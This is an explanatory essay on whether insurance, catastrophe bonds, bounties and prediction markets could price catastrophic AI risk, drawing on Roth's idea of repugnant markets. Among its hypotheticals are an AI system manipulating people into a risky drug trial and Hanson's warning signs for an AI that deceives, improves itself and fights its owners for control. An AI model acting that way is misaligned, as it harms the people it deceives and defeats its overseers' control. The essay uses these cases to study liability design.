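# Public repugnance as a limit on market mechanisms for managing catastrophic AI risk

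## What it means for a market to be repugnant

Several kinds of contract could put a price on the chance that an AI system causes a disaster. Governments could require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would charge more to developers they think are careless. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay a high yield until a defined disaster happens, when the investors lose their money. Companies or governments could pay bounties to people who find dangerous flaws, and traders could bet on whether a disaster will occur. Supporters hope that these prices would show how large the risk is and give developers a reason to reduce it. Critics object that somebody stands to profit from mass harm, or that a developer who has paid the premium has in effect bought permission to endanger everyone else.

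The US government has already met this objection, over terrorism. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the Policy Analysis Market, an online exchange that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was about to open. Traders would have bought contracts on events in the Middle East, including assassinations and attacks. By the next afternoon, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had announced that he and the head of DARPA had agreed to stop it, according to CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003). Yet the government already had a program to share insurers' losses from terrorism. The president had signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on 26 November 2002, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*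 explains that the act reimburses private insurers for part of what they pay out after an attack. Congress wrote the act to last three years and has extended it several times. In September 2026, both chambers passed a further seven-year extension, in versions that differ on key thresholds, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*.

The betting market ended about a day after its critics found it, while the insurance scheme has lasted 24 years. Why did only the insurance scheme survive, and which of the two would a market in AI disasters resemble? The simplest explanation, which may be right, is that people recoil from bets on death but not from insured buildings. However, the two schemes also differed in how many people needed them and in how well anyone expected them to work, so anyone who attributes the outcomes to disgust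 alone has to rule out those differences.

### Roth's definition

The usual starting point is the work of Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for research on market design. In *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) define a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to engage in and others think nobody should be allowed to engage in, although the objectors may suffer no easily measurable harm from it. Roth (2026) points out on his blog that the objectors may never learn that the transaction took place.

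Repugnance in this sense is a wish to forbid. Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) reports that Roth himself distinguishes it from disgust. A person can find oysters revolting without wanting to close oyster bars, and another can want to ban lending at interest for religious reasons without feeling disgusted by it. Only the wish to forbid closes markets, but disgust often contributes to that wish, which is why people use "repugnance" and "disgust" interchangeably.

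*Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth 2007) opens with the example of horse meat. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent to outlaw its sale for human consumption. The majority did not want other people to eat horses. Their law has nothing to do with hygiene or the humane treatment of horses, and it apparently leaves pet food containing horse meat legal. Interest on loans, by contrast, was once widely repugnant, but outside Islamic law it mostly no longer is.

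Roth knows the case of kidneys best, because he helped design kidney exchanges. Governments in the United States and Western Europe encourage people to donate organs but make it an offence to pay for one, even though the operation and its benefit to the patient are the same. In a kidney exchange, two patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors, so both get a transplant and nobody is paid. In 2007, the US House of Representatives voted 422 to 0 to exempt such swaps from the ban on payment.

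### A constraint as real as technology

Roth concludes from cases like these that distaste for a transaction is a limit on what a market designer can build, "every bit as real as the constraints imposed by technology". He directs this point at his fellow economists, who tend to assume that a clear enough account of the gains from trade will win over objectors. Decades of such accounts have mostly failed to persuade opponents of kidney sales. Roth compares the ban on selling kidneys with the technical obstacles to transplanting them from pigs. Removing either would end the shortage, and he declined to guess which would be overcome first. Nearly two decades later, Iran is still the only country with a legal market for kidney donors, according to an interviewer's summary that Roth reposted in 2026.

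A court ruling can remove a legal obstacle but not a technical one, such as a problem in immunology. Roth notes that a Massachusetts court ended that state's ban on same-sex marriage. In the published abstract of his essay, he warns that change in repugnance "can be quite slow", but in the abstract of an earlier manuscript he says that institutions can change fairly quickly once the underlying repugnance does. Opinion is also less fixed than the slow history suggests. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Markets and Morals*, cite research in which people who learned about the organ shortage became significantly more willing to support a regulated market in organs. However, expressing support in a survey commits people to nothing, and in a referendum campaign they would also hear from opponents.

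Roth makes only modest claims about predicting which markets people will find repugnant, and two of his examples show why. In 1990 Congress let power companies trade permits to pollute, and although some critics disliked selling such a right, the law passed with little public controversy. A year later a World Bank memo, signed by its chief economist Lawrence Summers, suggested that it would be efficient to locate polluting industries in poor countries, and it set off what Roth calls a firestorm. Both proposals would move pollution to wherever it was cheapest, yet they met very different reactions, which suggests that it would be hard to forecast from first principles how the public would receive a market in AI risk.

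### Repugnance and the other reasons to say no

People also oppose markets because they cost too much, work badly, treat somebody unfairly or put bystanders at risk. Unlike repugnance, these ordinary objections can be answered by a designer. A rough test is whether the critic would still want the market closed if the fault were repaired. If private investors had paid for the Pentagon's exchange, that would have answered the complaint about public money, but not the complaint that no decent government runs a betting shop on murder.

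In practice, critics seldom separate their reasons like this. Within two sentences of his Senate speech, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, Dorgan (2003) called the exchange a waste of taxpayers' money, offensive, and of no value to anyone. We can't tell from the speech which of these reasons would have been enough on its own for him to oppose it.

Unfairness is the hardest to separate from repugnance, because it seems to be part of it. Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026), in *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, gave 1,073 people in the United States and Europe short descriptions of contested deals, such as a kidney sale, and varied the incomes of buyer and seller. When a buyer on about $101,000 a year dealt with a seller on about $33,000, respondents' willingness to prevent the deal was 7.3 percentage points higher than when both were well off, a rise of about 21%. Poverty alone did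 not explain this, since opposition rose only modestly when both parties were poor. A high price slightly increased opposition when incomes were equal, but a low price did so when they were unequal, which complicates the search for a simple rule.

A cancelled market is limited evidence of public repugnance for two further reasons. First, bans are a poor guide to what the public thinks. Roth and Wang surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States about prostitution, surrogacy and kidney exchange between rich and poor countries. At least three-quarters of respondents in every country favoured legalising such kidney exchange, including in Germany, where the law essentially rules it out. Majorities in all four countries favoured legal surrogacy, though Germany and Spain forbid it. Officials who cancel a market may therefore be judging public opinion correctly, or they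 may be responding only to a few colleagues and that morning's headlines. Second, people with money at stake can use moral arguments to protect their interests. Roth suggests that life insurers may have done this when they lobbied against investors who buy dying people's policies, since those investors also hurt the insurers' business.

Under Roth's definition, the people who object to a repugnant market are not affected by it themselves. Markets in AI disasters may not meet this condition. If a wager on an AI catastrophe gave somebody a reason to cause one, or if insurance made developers reckless, every objector would be a potential victim, and wanting to forbid the market would be self-defence. Whether an objection counts as repugnance therefore depends partly on whether the market makes the disaster more likely.

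### Four ideas from insurance

Insurance turns a small chance of a ruinous loss into a certain, affordable cost. Suppose 10,000 firms each run a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing $10 million. About ten of them will suffer the loss each year, for a total of $100 million, so each firm pays $10,000 plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit. This works only if the losses are roughly independent. If one event can strike all 10,000 firms together, the pool holds far too little to cover the losses. This is the usual argument for a government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover.

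Insurable interest is the rule that people may insure only against losses they would suffer themselves. A stranger, for example, cannot insure someone else's house against fire. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the reason in a 1911 Supreme Court opinion that Roth quotes. He wrote that a policy on the life of someone in whom the holder has no interest gives the holder "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". The rule is the traditional legal boundary between insurance and gambling. Prediction markets don't have this rule, so anyone may buy a contract that pays if a stated event happens, and Roth still worries about the consequences. In an interview for The New Bazaar's *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), he discussed "sinister interests" in sports betting, where a gambler can ask a player to miss a free throw, and saw signs of something similar in prediction markets.

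Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care to prevent a loss, or even to cause one, because someone else will pay for it. An insurable interest does not remove this tendency. The owner of a fully insured factory has such an interest but may still neglect the sprinklers. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of the loss, carrying out inspections, and raising premiums for bad conduct.

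A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award against it, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a system that could do $100 billion of damage, and a $5 million precaution would lower the chance of that accident by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $100 million to society but only $1 million to the developer, which can lose at most $1 billion. A developer that considers only its own expected losses will skip the precaution. The most common argument for compulsory insurance is that it addresses this problem, because the insurer has more money to lose and can demand the precaution as a condition of cover.

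How far that argument applies depends on the size of the disaster. "Catastrophic AI risk" includes events that resemble existing disasters, such as a very costly accident in a system that many firms rely on, or an attack in which someone uses AI to disable a power grid. It also includes more severe events, such as pandemics from pathogens designed with AI help and AI systems escaping human control, and at the extreme, human extinction. After a grid failure, there are still people to compensate and companies able to pay them. Extinction would leave neither, so an insurance policy or a winning bet would be worthless, and any price on that risk can only have an effect beforehand.

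### Reading the record

A proposed or existing market in disaster can meet one of four fates:

| Outcome | What happens | What it can show about repugnance |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn before launch | The sponsor gives up before anyone can trade or buy cover | Objections can stop a market on which nobody yet depends |
| Launched and then ended | The market operates for a time and closes | Nothing, until the cause of the closure is known |
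| Attacked and kept | Moral critics force officials or sponsors to answer them, and the market continues or wins renewal | A market can survive a backlash |
| Never seriously attacked | The market runs without a moral objection that anyone in charge has to answer | The design avoids a backlash; whether it would withstand one remains unknown |

The last two outcomes are easy to confuse, and confusing them would make the markets look better able to withstand moral objections than the evidence shows. Terrorism insurance has been renewed many times, but a renewal counts as survival only if someone with influence called the scheme immoral and failed to stop it.

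A market can fail because of disgust, poor design or money. Poor design includes a payout trigger that responds too late, or a contract that a bettor can manipulate. Financial failure is probably more common, and happens when buyers find the cover too expensive or a sponsor stops paying the subsidy. The timing of the closure helps to distinguish these causes. A market that closes after years of thin trading very likely failed for lack of customers, even if it drew a few angry editorials along the way. Lack of customers does not explain a closure within days of a denunciation, before the market has produced any results to judge.

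The known cases are few and are not a random sample. Scandals lead to hearings and newspaper stories, while a contract that has worked uneventfully for decades attracts little writing, and a proposal that a nervous official shelved after one meeting attracts none. The missing cases could bias the picture in either direction. If two markets had been withdrawn and five had survived, it would therefore not follow that the next has a five-in-seven chance of surviving. A single well-documented case, in which the order of events shows what ended the market, can be more informative than the count.

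## How insurance, catastrophe bonds, bounties and wagers would price AI risk

Insurance, bonds, bounties and wagers differ mainly in who provides the money and when it changes hands. An insurer collects a premium every year and pays victims after an accident. Bond investors hand over their money at the start and get it back only if no disaster happens. Most bounties pay out before any serious harm occurs, and a wager moves money between people who may have nothing to do with AI. These details determine whether a careless developer pays more than a careful one, and who ends up richer after a catastrophe.

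### Compulsory insurance

The simplest scheme is a law that forbids a company to train or release a powerful AI system unless it holds liability cover of, say, $10 billion. The developer pays a premium each year. If its system hurts people, they sue, and the insurer pays what the court awards. Suppose the insurer estimates the yearly chance of a $10 billion claim at one in 1,000 for a careful developer and one in 200 for a careless one. Expected claims are $10 million a year for the careful developer and $50 million for the careless one, so the careless developer pays about $40 million a year more in premiums.

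Insurers can also influence a customer's behavior directly. Besides inspections and shared losses, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists methods such as refusing cover to companies that ignore safety standards and rejecting claims from companies that broke the policy's terms. For insurance to reduce risk, this pressure has to outweigh the moral hazard it creates. In the cases Trout collects, some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others underpriced risk to win business or encouraged box-checking.

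Trout concludes that insurance can do the most good where a catastrophe would harm people outside a company's customer base, because they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Trout therefore recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because that company would still carry its own risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but says the company did not fund the research.

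The hard part is finding the one-in-1,000 figure. Car insurers work from millions of past accidents, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. That would give insurers a starting figure, though nobody could check it against experience.

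### Charging for catastrophes that nobody could pay for

Compulsory insurance covers harm only up to the largest sum insurers can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would get around this limit by charging developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, struggles to find volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages because a system that deceives people might have done something far worse, and the companies responsible took that risk by training and deploying it.

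Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to each plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm, judged at the time of training or release, from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

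Weil's example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a court valued extinction at $10 million for each of eight billion people, the total would be $80 quadrillion, and N would be one-millionth of that, or $80 billion. A plaintiff with 1% of the compensable harm and an injury of average relevance would receive $800 million on top of ordinary damages. A developer could reduce this bill by making catastrophe less likely, but not by making small accidents rarer, unless it eliminated them.

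That exception is a weakness. Weil concedes, in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might work hard to eliminate the warning signs while doing little about the catastrophe itself. The scheme also needs many near misses. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but that with only ten, the damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. If the insurable maximum were $10 billion, liability across 1,000 near misses could total $10 trillion. That is on the scale of a severe pandemic, but even on Weil's favourable assumption, developers would pay for only one eight-thousandth of the $80 quadrillion in the extinction example.

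Weil expects that legislatures would also have to change the law, because American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harms that did not occur. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages for such harms would work even then. Trout argues that courts would guess at the risk case by case, and that developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety research.

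In *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a cruder formula that doesn't require a court to estimate the chance of extinction. It is meant for "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast and escapes its owners. He would set damages at D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M and F are constants that lawmakers choose, and N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include intentional deception, self-improvement and fighting its owners for control. If M is $1 million, F is 3 and the harm is $10 million, the developer owes $11 million if none of the signs contributed, $33 million if one did and about $2.7 billion if five did. Hanson would also require insurance, since few companies could pay the larger sums. A reply also titled *Foom Liability* suggests that the most ambitious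 labs should insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

### A cap on liability, or a fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows from American nuclear law to propose "limited, strict, and exclusive" developer liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Limited liability caps what developers owe, which keeps premiums affordable. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Strict liability means that victims need not prove carelessness. Exclusive liability means that they can sue only the developer, so insurers don't pay for the same accident under many different policies.

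Bankruptcy already caps what a developer can lose, so a liability cap is less of a gift to the industry than it looks. In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 billion skipped a $5 million precaution that was worth $100 million to society. With compulsory cover up to a $50 billion cap, that precaution would save the insurer $50 million in expected claims, so the insurer would demand it. If the precaution cost $70 million, however, the insurer would not require it, although society would still gain from it. Weil objects to caps for this kind of reason, arguing that they make sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

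Trout also argues for compulsory insurance on the grounds that the developers that push ahead fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, so the threat of future lawsuits won't worry them. With compulsory insurance, they would have to pay a premium now, whether or not they believe in the risk.

Trout proposes that the government promise to pay for disasters too large for any insurer to cover, and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If a government agency put the cost of a disaster at $1 trillion, and experts estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a particular run would cause it, the fee would be $100 million. A developer that convinced the experts that its methods were safer would pay less. Because developers pay the fee in advance, it gives them a reason to be careful even if the government could not keep its promise. Trout acknowledges that neither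 governments nor companies could pay for extinction.

The experts would include the developers, who know most about their systems and have the most reason to lie. To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster exceeds 1%. Respondents predict on average that 15% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. An answer's score is usually the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so each "yes" earns ln(30/15), about 0.69, and each "no" earns ln(70/85), about −0.19. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too.

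Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests setting each developer's fee without using its own risk estimates. Those estimates would then affect only its competitors' fees, which it would have no reason to keep low. Developers could get around this by all agreeing to understate the risk, so Trout proposes heavy fines for such collusion and modest rewards for anyone who reports it.

The fees would help pay for safety research, under a matching rule that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing. Trout admits that both the survey method and the matching rule have had little testing outside theory.

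### Spreading the loss across the industry

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers of cover. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. The private insurer charges careless developers more, as already described. But unless the government also charges by risk, careless developers won't pay more for the top layer, and the price signal will be weakest for the worst disasters.

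Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group of more than thirty people from insurers, universities and AI companies, expect most of the money to cover catastrophes to come from developers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they favour a mutual in which developers would in effect insure one another, with government cover for losses above the mutual's limit. In return for that cover, the government could demand better security and more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

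In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) reaches a similar result without an insurer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, its competitors would pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. For example, if the damage were $10 billion and the developer could pay $4 billion, four rivals with risk shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% would owe $2.4 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.6 billion. Friedman expects this liability to lead companies to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on audits.

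A developer might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for the damage it causes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals owe nothing until that developer has exhausted its own funds. Measuring riskiness is a larger problem. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, but those figures measure a company's size. A large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one, and could reduce its share only by shrinking.

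### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is a form of insurance in which the money for the payout is set aside in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes such bonds for AI. A developer issues the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors interest, called the coupon, in place of an insurance premium. If an event meets the conditions set in the bond, known as the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back at the end of the bond's term.

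Reti and Weil estimate the coupon by assuming that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. A 2% payment would only make up for those losses, and investors want much more than that for a risk nobody understands well. Reti and Weil therefore add a margin of four to six times the expected loss:

- at a multiple of 4, the coupon is 2% + 4 × 2% = 10%
- at a multiple of 6, the coupon is 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

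Reti and Weil suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. The collateral would be about $357 million if that $50 million is 14% of it, and $500 million if it is 10%. They round this to $350–500 million and call it a floor, which legal mandates and investor confidence could raise to $3–5 billion within years.

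These are small sums for catastrophe cover. The bonds would pay out an average of $7–10 million a year, so developers would pay at least five times what they could expect to get back. Even at that price, $500 million would cover only 5% of a $10 billion disaster, and less than 0.5% of the $125 billion of damage that Friedman cites for Hurricane Katrina.

Reti and Weil care at least as much about prevention as about compensation. They want an independent body to score each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, using safety tests and audits, and to add a surcharge to the coupon a developer pays on its catastrophe bonds if it scores badly. If a safe developer pays 10% and a careless one 14%, each on $100 million of cover, the careless developer pays an extra $4 million a year. Reti and Weil estimate that leading labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance,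 so $4 million would hardly change what they do. For the penalty to reach $40 million, each developer would need about $1 billion of cover. The bonds might have more effect through disclosure, because investors would insist on published risk figures and outside audits before they bought.

Much also depends on who compiles the index. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on the assessment. The compilers of an index would have no capital at stake, and the bond investors who did would be relying on the index.

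The trigger is harder to design than the coupon. Reti and Weil consider three kinds:

- **A court award.** The bond pays when a court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate but slow, and both victims and investors could wait years.
- **A measured event.** A parametric trigger might be an AI system gaining access, on its own, to resources above a set threshold. The payout is fast, but the event might occur without doing any damage, or a disaster might happen without it.
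- **Industry-wide losses.** The bond pays when total losses from AI pass a set level. Nobody has to prove which company was at fault, but a careless developer then shares the cost of its failures with careful ones.

One proposal for AI catastrophe bonds combines two triggers, so that a measured failure moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it. Basis risk is the danger that a trigger fails to match the actual damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates this risk as high for AI bonds and concludes that the market lacks an AI-specific measure on which to base a trigger.

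In a variant called the AI risk bond, each developer would choose its own trigger. The bond is meant for failures of present systems, such as stating falsehoods confidently or exploiting loopholes in instructions, rather than for extreme catastrophes. Auditors would rate the developer's safety practices and its trigger, and investors would demand a higher yield if they thought the trigger was too weak or vague.

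However, a developer seems to have an incentive to choose a weak trigger, one that almost nothing would meet, because it makes the bond cheaper to issue. If a safe asset returns 4% and a bond has a 2% chance of losing everything, an investor who is indifferent to risk needs a return of about 6.1% (1.04/0.98 − 1). If the developer rewrites the trigger so that the chance falls to 0.1%, the investor needs only 4.1%. Somebody other than the developer and its investors would therefore have to set a minimum standard for the trigger.

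Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought AI catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also stay away because the trigger was unclear or because developers knew far more about the risk. Trout and Koyejo's group stresses this gap in knowledge, and notes that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that investors had seen no new cyber catastrophe bonds of the standard, privately placed kind that year, and attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market.

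### Bounties

The most familiar bounty is a reward for finding a flaw. A developer might offer $50,000 to anyone who can get its model to give instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. It would pay $2 million if outsiders found 40 such flaws and $250,000 if they found five, so in that sense a riskier developer would pay more. Voluntary bounties are a good way to find flaws, but they price risk poorly because the developer decides how much to offer and which flaws count. Even the most reckless developer can avoid paying by not offering a bounty.

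Whistleblower awards do not depend on a company's goodwill, because the government fines the company for breaking the law and gives part of the fine to the person who reported it. At a 20% share, a $100 million fine would earn the whistleblower $20 million. According to Stanford Law School, the US government already rewards people who report fraudulent war contracts, terrorism, Medicaid fraud and violations of environmental law. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes such rewards for AI, cites the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, as evidence that they can expose organised wrongdoing.

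In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson proposes a whole system of law enforcement built on this idea. Everyone would carry insurance against legal penalties, fines would replace most other punishments, and private bounty hunters would compete to prove violations in court. His *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* calls this system "fine-insured bounties" and sets the fine at the harm done by one more violation, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the costs of enforcement.

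Suppose that releasing an AI model without required safety tests does $50 million of expected harm, and that bounty hunters catch one violation in four. Leaving out enforcement costs, the fine would be $50 million ÷ 25%, or $200 million. An insurer that thinks a developer has a 10% chance of breaking the rule in a given year would expect to pay 10% × 25% × $200 million, or $5 million, and would charge at least that. For a developer with a 1% chance, it would expect to pay $500,000. The insurer would also have a reason to monitor the developer, since it would have to pay the fine.

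Hanson warns that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can cause crime. If the fine were $200 million and the bounty $300 million, a developer could break the rule, have a friend report it, and split $100 million of public money with the friend. *Fine Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent* notes that equal amounts create a different loophole, because a developer that turns itself in collects its own fine as the bounty.

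That post, which its writer calls a "hare-brained scheme", would fine anyone who tries to advance AI at all. It predicts that insurers would charge more to people with a history of buying the specialised chips. It would use the price to stop AI development, whereas the other proposals would let development continue at a price. In both cases, payment is due when somebody proves a violation, which can be long before any disaster. A bounty can therefore deter conduct that risks extinction, provided the law already forbids it and an outsider can recognise it.

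### Wagers

An event contract on an AI disaster might pay $1 if an AI system causes at least $10 billion of damage before the end of next year, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 3 cents, which implies that traders put the chance at roughly 3%. A buyer of a million "yes" contracts pays $30,000, and the traders who hold "no" put up $970,000. If the disaster happens, the "yes" buyer collects $1 million, for a profit of $970,000. If it doesn't, the "no" holders make $30,000.

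Developers pay nothing in this exchange, so a market of this kind makes a careless developer pay only if somebody else acts on the price. An exchange could list a separate contract for each developer, and insurers could use the prices to set premiums. A regulator could go further and charge each developer the price multiplied by $10 billion, or $500 million at 5 cents and $100 million at 1 cent. But the more a regulator relied on the price, the less reliable it would become, because developers would have more reason to manipulate it. Under this charge, a developer could save $400 million a year by pushing its own price down from 5 cents to 1 cent, and in a thinly traded market it might do so by spending a few million dollars on "no" contracts.

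Wagers can also compete with bounties. An engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw could report it for a $50,000 reward, or keep quiet and buy "yes" contracts. Purchases by insiders would make the price more accurate, but the flaw would remain. Other buyers would have more innocent motives, such as a power company that might buy "yes" contracts to cover its losses if an attack shut down its grid, much as it would buy insurance.

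Markets cannot price the risk of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2035 would trade near zero even if the true chance were 10% or higher, because no winner could collect. Smaller disasters cause a milder version of this problem. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Foom Liability* questions whether markets would still be solvent, or able to settle bets, after an event that killed a billion people. If traders think they might not be paid, the price will understate the danger.

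Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist, who expects to survive, pays first. For example, the optimist pays $100 now, and the pessimist repays $200 if both are alive in 2035. Ignoring interest, the pessimist breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%, since 0.5 × $200 = $100. The optimist has to trust that the pessimist will save $200 despite expecting the world to end, and the terms also depend on how much each of them wants cash now.

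### A $10 billion disaster under each mechanism

Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a power grid and causes $10 billion of damage. Suppose also that the insurance policy covers the full amount, the bonds hold $500 million of collateral, and the developer had skipped a required safety test. The table uses the figures above to show what happens to the money under each mechanism on its own.

| Mechanism | Who loses money | Who receives money | Who profits from the disaster |
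|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer and its reinsurers, up to $10 billion | Victims, as compensation | Nobody |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors lose $500 million, and the developer or the victims bear the other $9.5 billion | Victims, as partial compensation | Nobody, unless investors have hedged |
| Fine-insured bounties | The developer's insurer, which pays a $200 million fine | Whoever proves the violation in court | The bounty hunter, if the disaster brought the violation to light |
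| Wagers | Holders of "no" contracts lose $970,000 | Holders of "yes" contracts | Holders of "yes" contracts gain $970,000 |

Bond investors thus want the grid to stay up and holders of "yes" contracts profit if it fails, although critics could describe both as gambling on the disaster. Investors who had held the bonds for five years at a 10% coupon would have received $250 million in interest, but the disaster would still leave them $250 million worse off overall.

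The hedge that Reti and Weil suggest could let bondholders profit from an AI disaster. They point out that a disaster would probably also drive down the share prices of AI companies, so investors would lose on their bonds just when their other holdings were falling. They suggest that investors could earn the coupon while betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of the bonds and has sold short $20 million of AI shares, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the disaster wipes out the bonds and halves the share price, the investor loses $10 million on the bonds, makes $10 million on the shares and comes out even. With $40 million sold short, the investor would make a net profit of $10 million and so would have the same interest in the disaster as someone holding "yes" contracts.

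## Whether it is wrong to profit from a catastrophe

A "yes" contract and a heavily hedged catastrophe bond could both leave somebody richer after an AI disaster. Some critics object that such a person might cause the disaster. Others think the profit would be wrong even if it didn't affect anyone's conduct. Insurance avoids most of this criticism but faces a different objection, that developers who have paid to insure a risk will feel free to take it.

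### A reason to cause the disaster

Critics objected that the Pentagon's terrorism exchange could encourage sabotage. The exchange relied on traders seeking profit, and Richey (2005), in *Thoughts on the Theory and Practice of Speculative Markets qua Event Predictors*, argued that such a trader would buy contracts on an attack and then make sure it happened. A terrorist group could use its winnings from one attack to pay for the next. According to Santa Clara University's *Prediction Markets Mirror the Effects of Transactional Leadership*, one senator asked whether a market move towards a leader's assassination would lead to that leader's death.

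The motive for sabotage grows with the amount one person can bet. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI disaster happens this year trades at 2 cents. If the exchange limits each trader to $100, a saboteur can buy 5,000 contracts and make $4,900 by causing the disaster, which is very little for a crime on this scale. With $1 million, the saboteur could buy 50 million contracts and make $49 million.

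Placing that $1 million would be difficult, because other traders would have to risk $49 million on the opposite side. The price would also rise as the saboteur bought, and the jump might alert the exchange. At an average price of 10 cents, the same stake would earn $9 million. But a $100 limit works only if the exchange can stop people from opening several accounts. With a thousand accounts under false names, the saboteur could still make $4.9 million.

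Saboteurs can already profit from disasters in ordinary markets. For example, a terrorist could buy oil futures before attacking a refinery. A comment to the US derivatives regulator, published on Midas Oracle, a website about prediction markets, uses this point to argue against banning contracts on terrorism and assassination. According to the comment, the oil futures scheme is much more likely than a plot involving event contracts.

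The equivalent for AI would be to short the developer's shares. Suppose a disaster would halve the share price, and a broker requires short sellers to put up half the value of the shares they borrow. A $1 million stake would then support a $2 million position and earn $1 million, compared with $49 million from the contracts. However, the market for a large company's shares is much deeper, so a saboteur with $50 million could probably short $100 million of shares without attracting much attention, and would make $50 million. Event contracts therefore add little to a rich saboteur's temptation but could add a lot to a poor one's, unless the exchange keeps positions small.

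A bettor might also do harm by keeping quiet. The engineer in the earlier example could report a dangerous flaw for a $50,000 reward or bet on the disaster it might cause. If the flaw has a 10% chance of causing that disaster this year, each dollar bet at a price of 2 cents returns $5 on average, a profit of $4. A $12,500 bet would therefore earn as much as the reward on average, while a $100 bet would earn only $400. An exchange could ban employees of AI companies from trading, but it would then lose the traders who know the most.

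The insurable-interest rule is a more general answer. If an exchange adopted it, people could buy "yes" contracts only up to the amount they stood to lose. This would remove the motive for sabotage, but the price would probably understate the danger, because outsiders who thought 2 cents was too low could not buy, while those who thought it too high could still sell.

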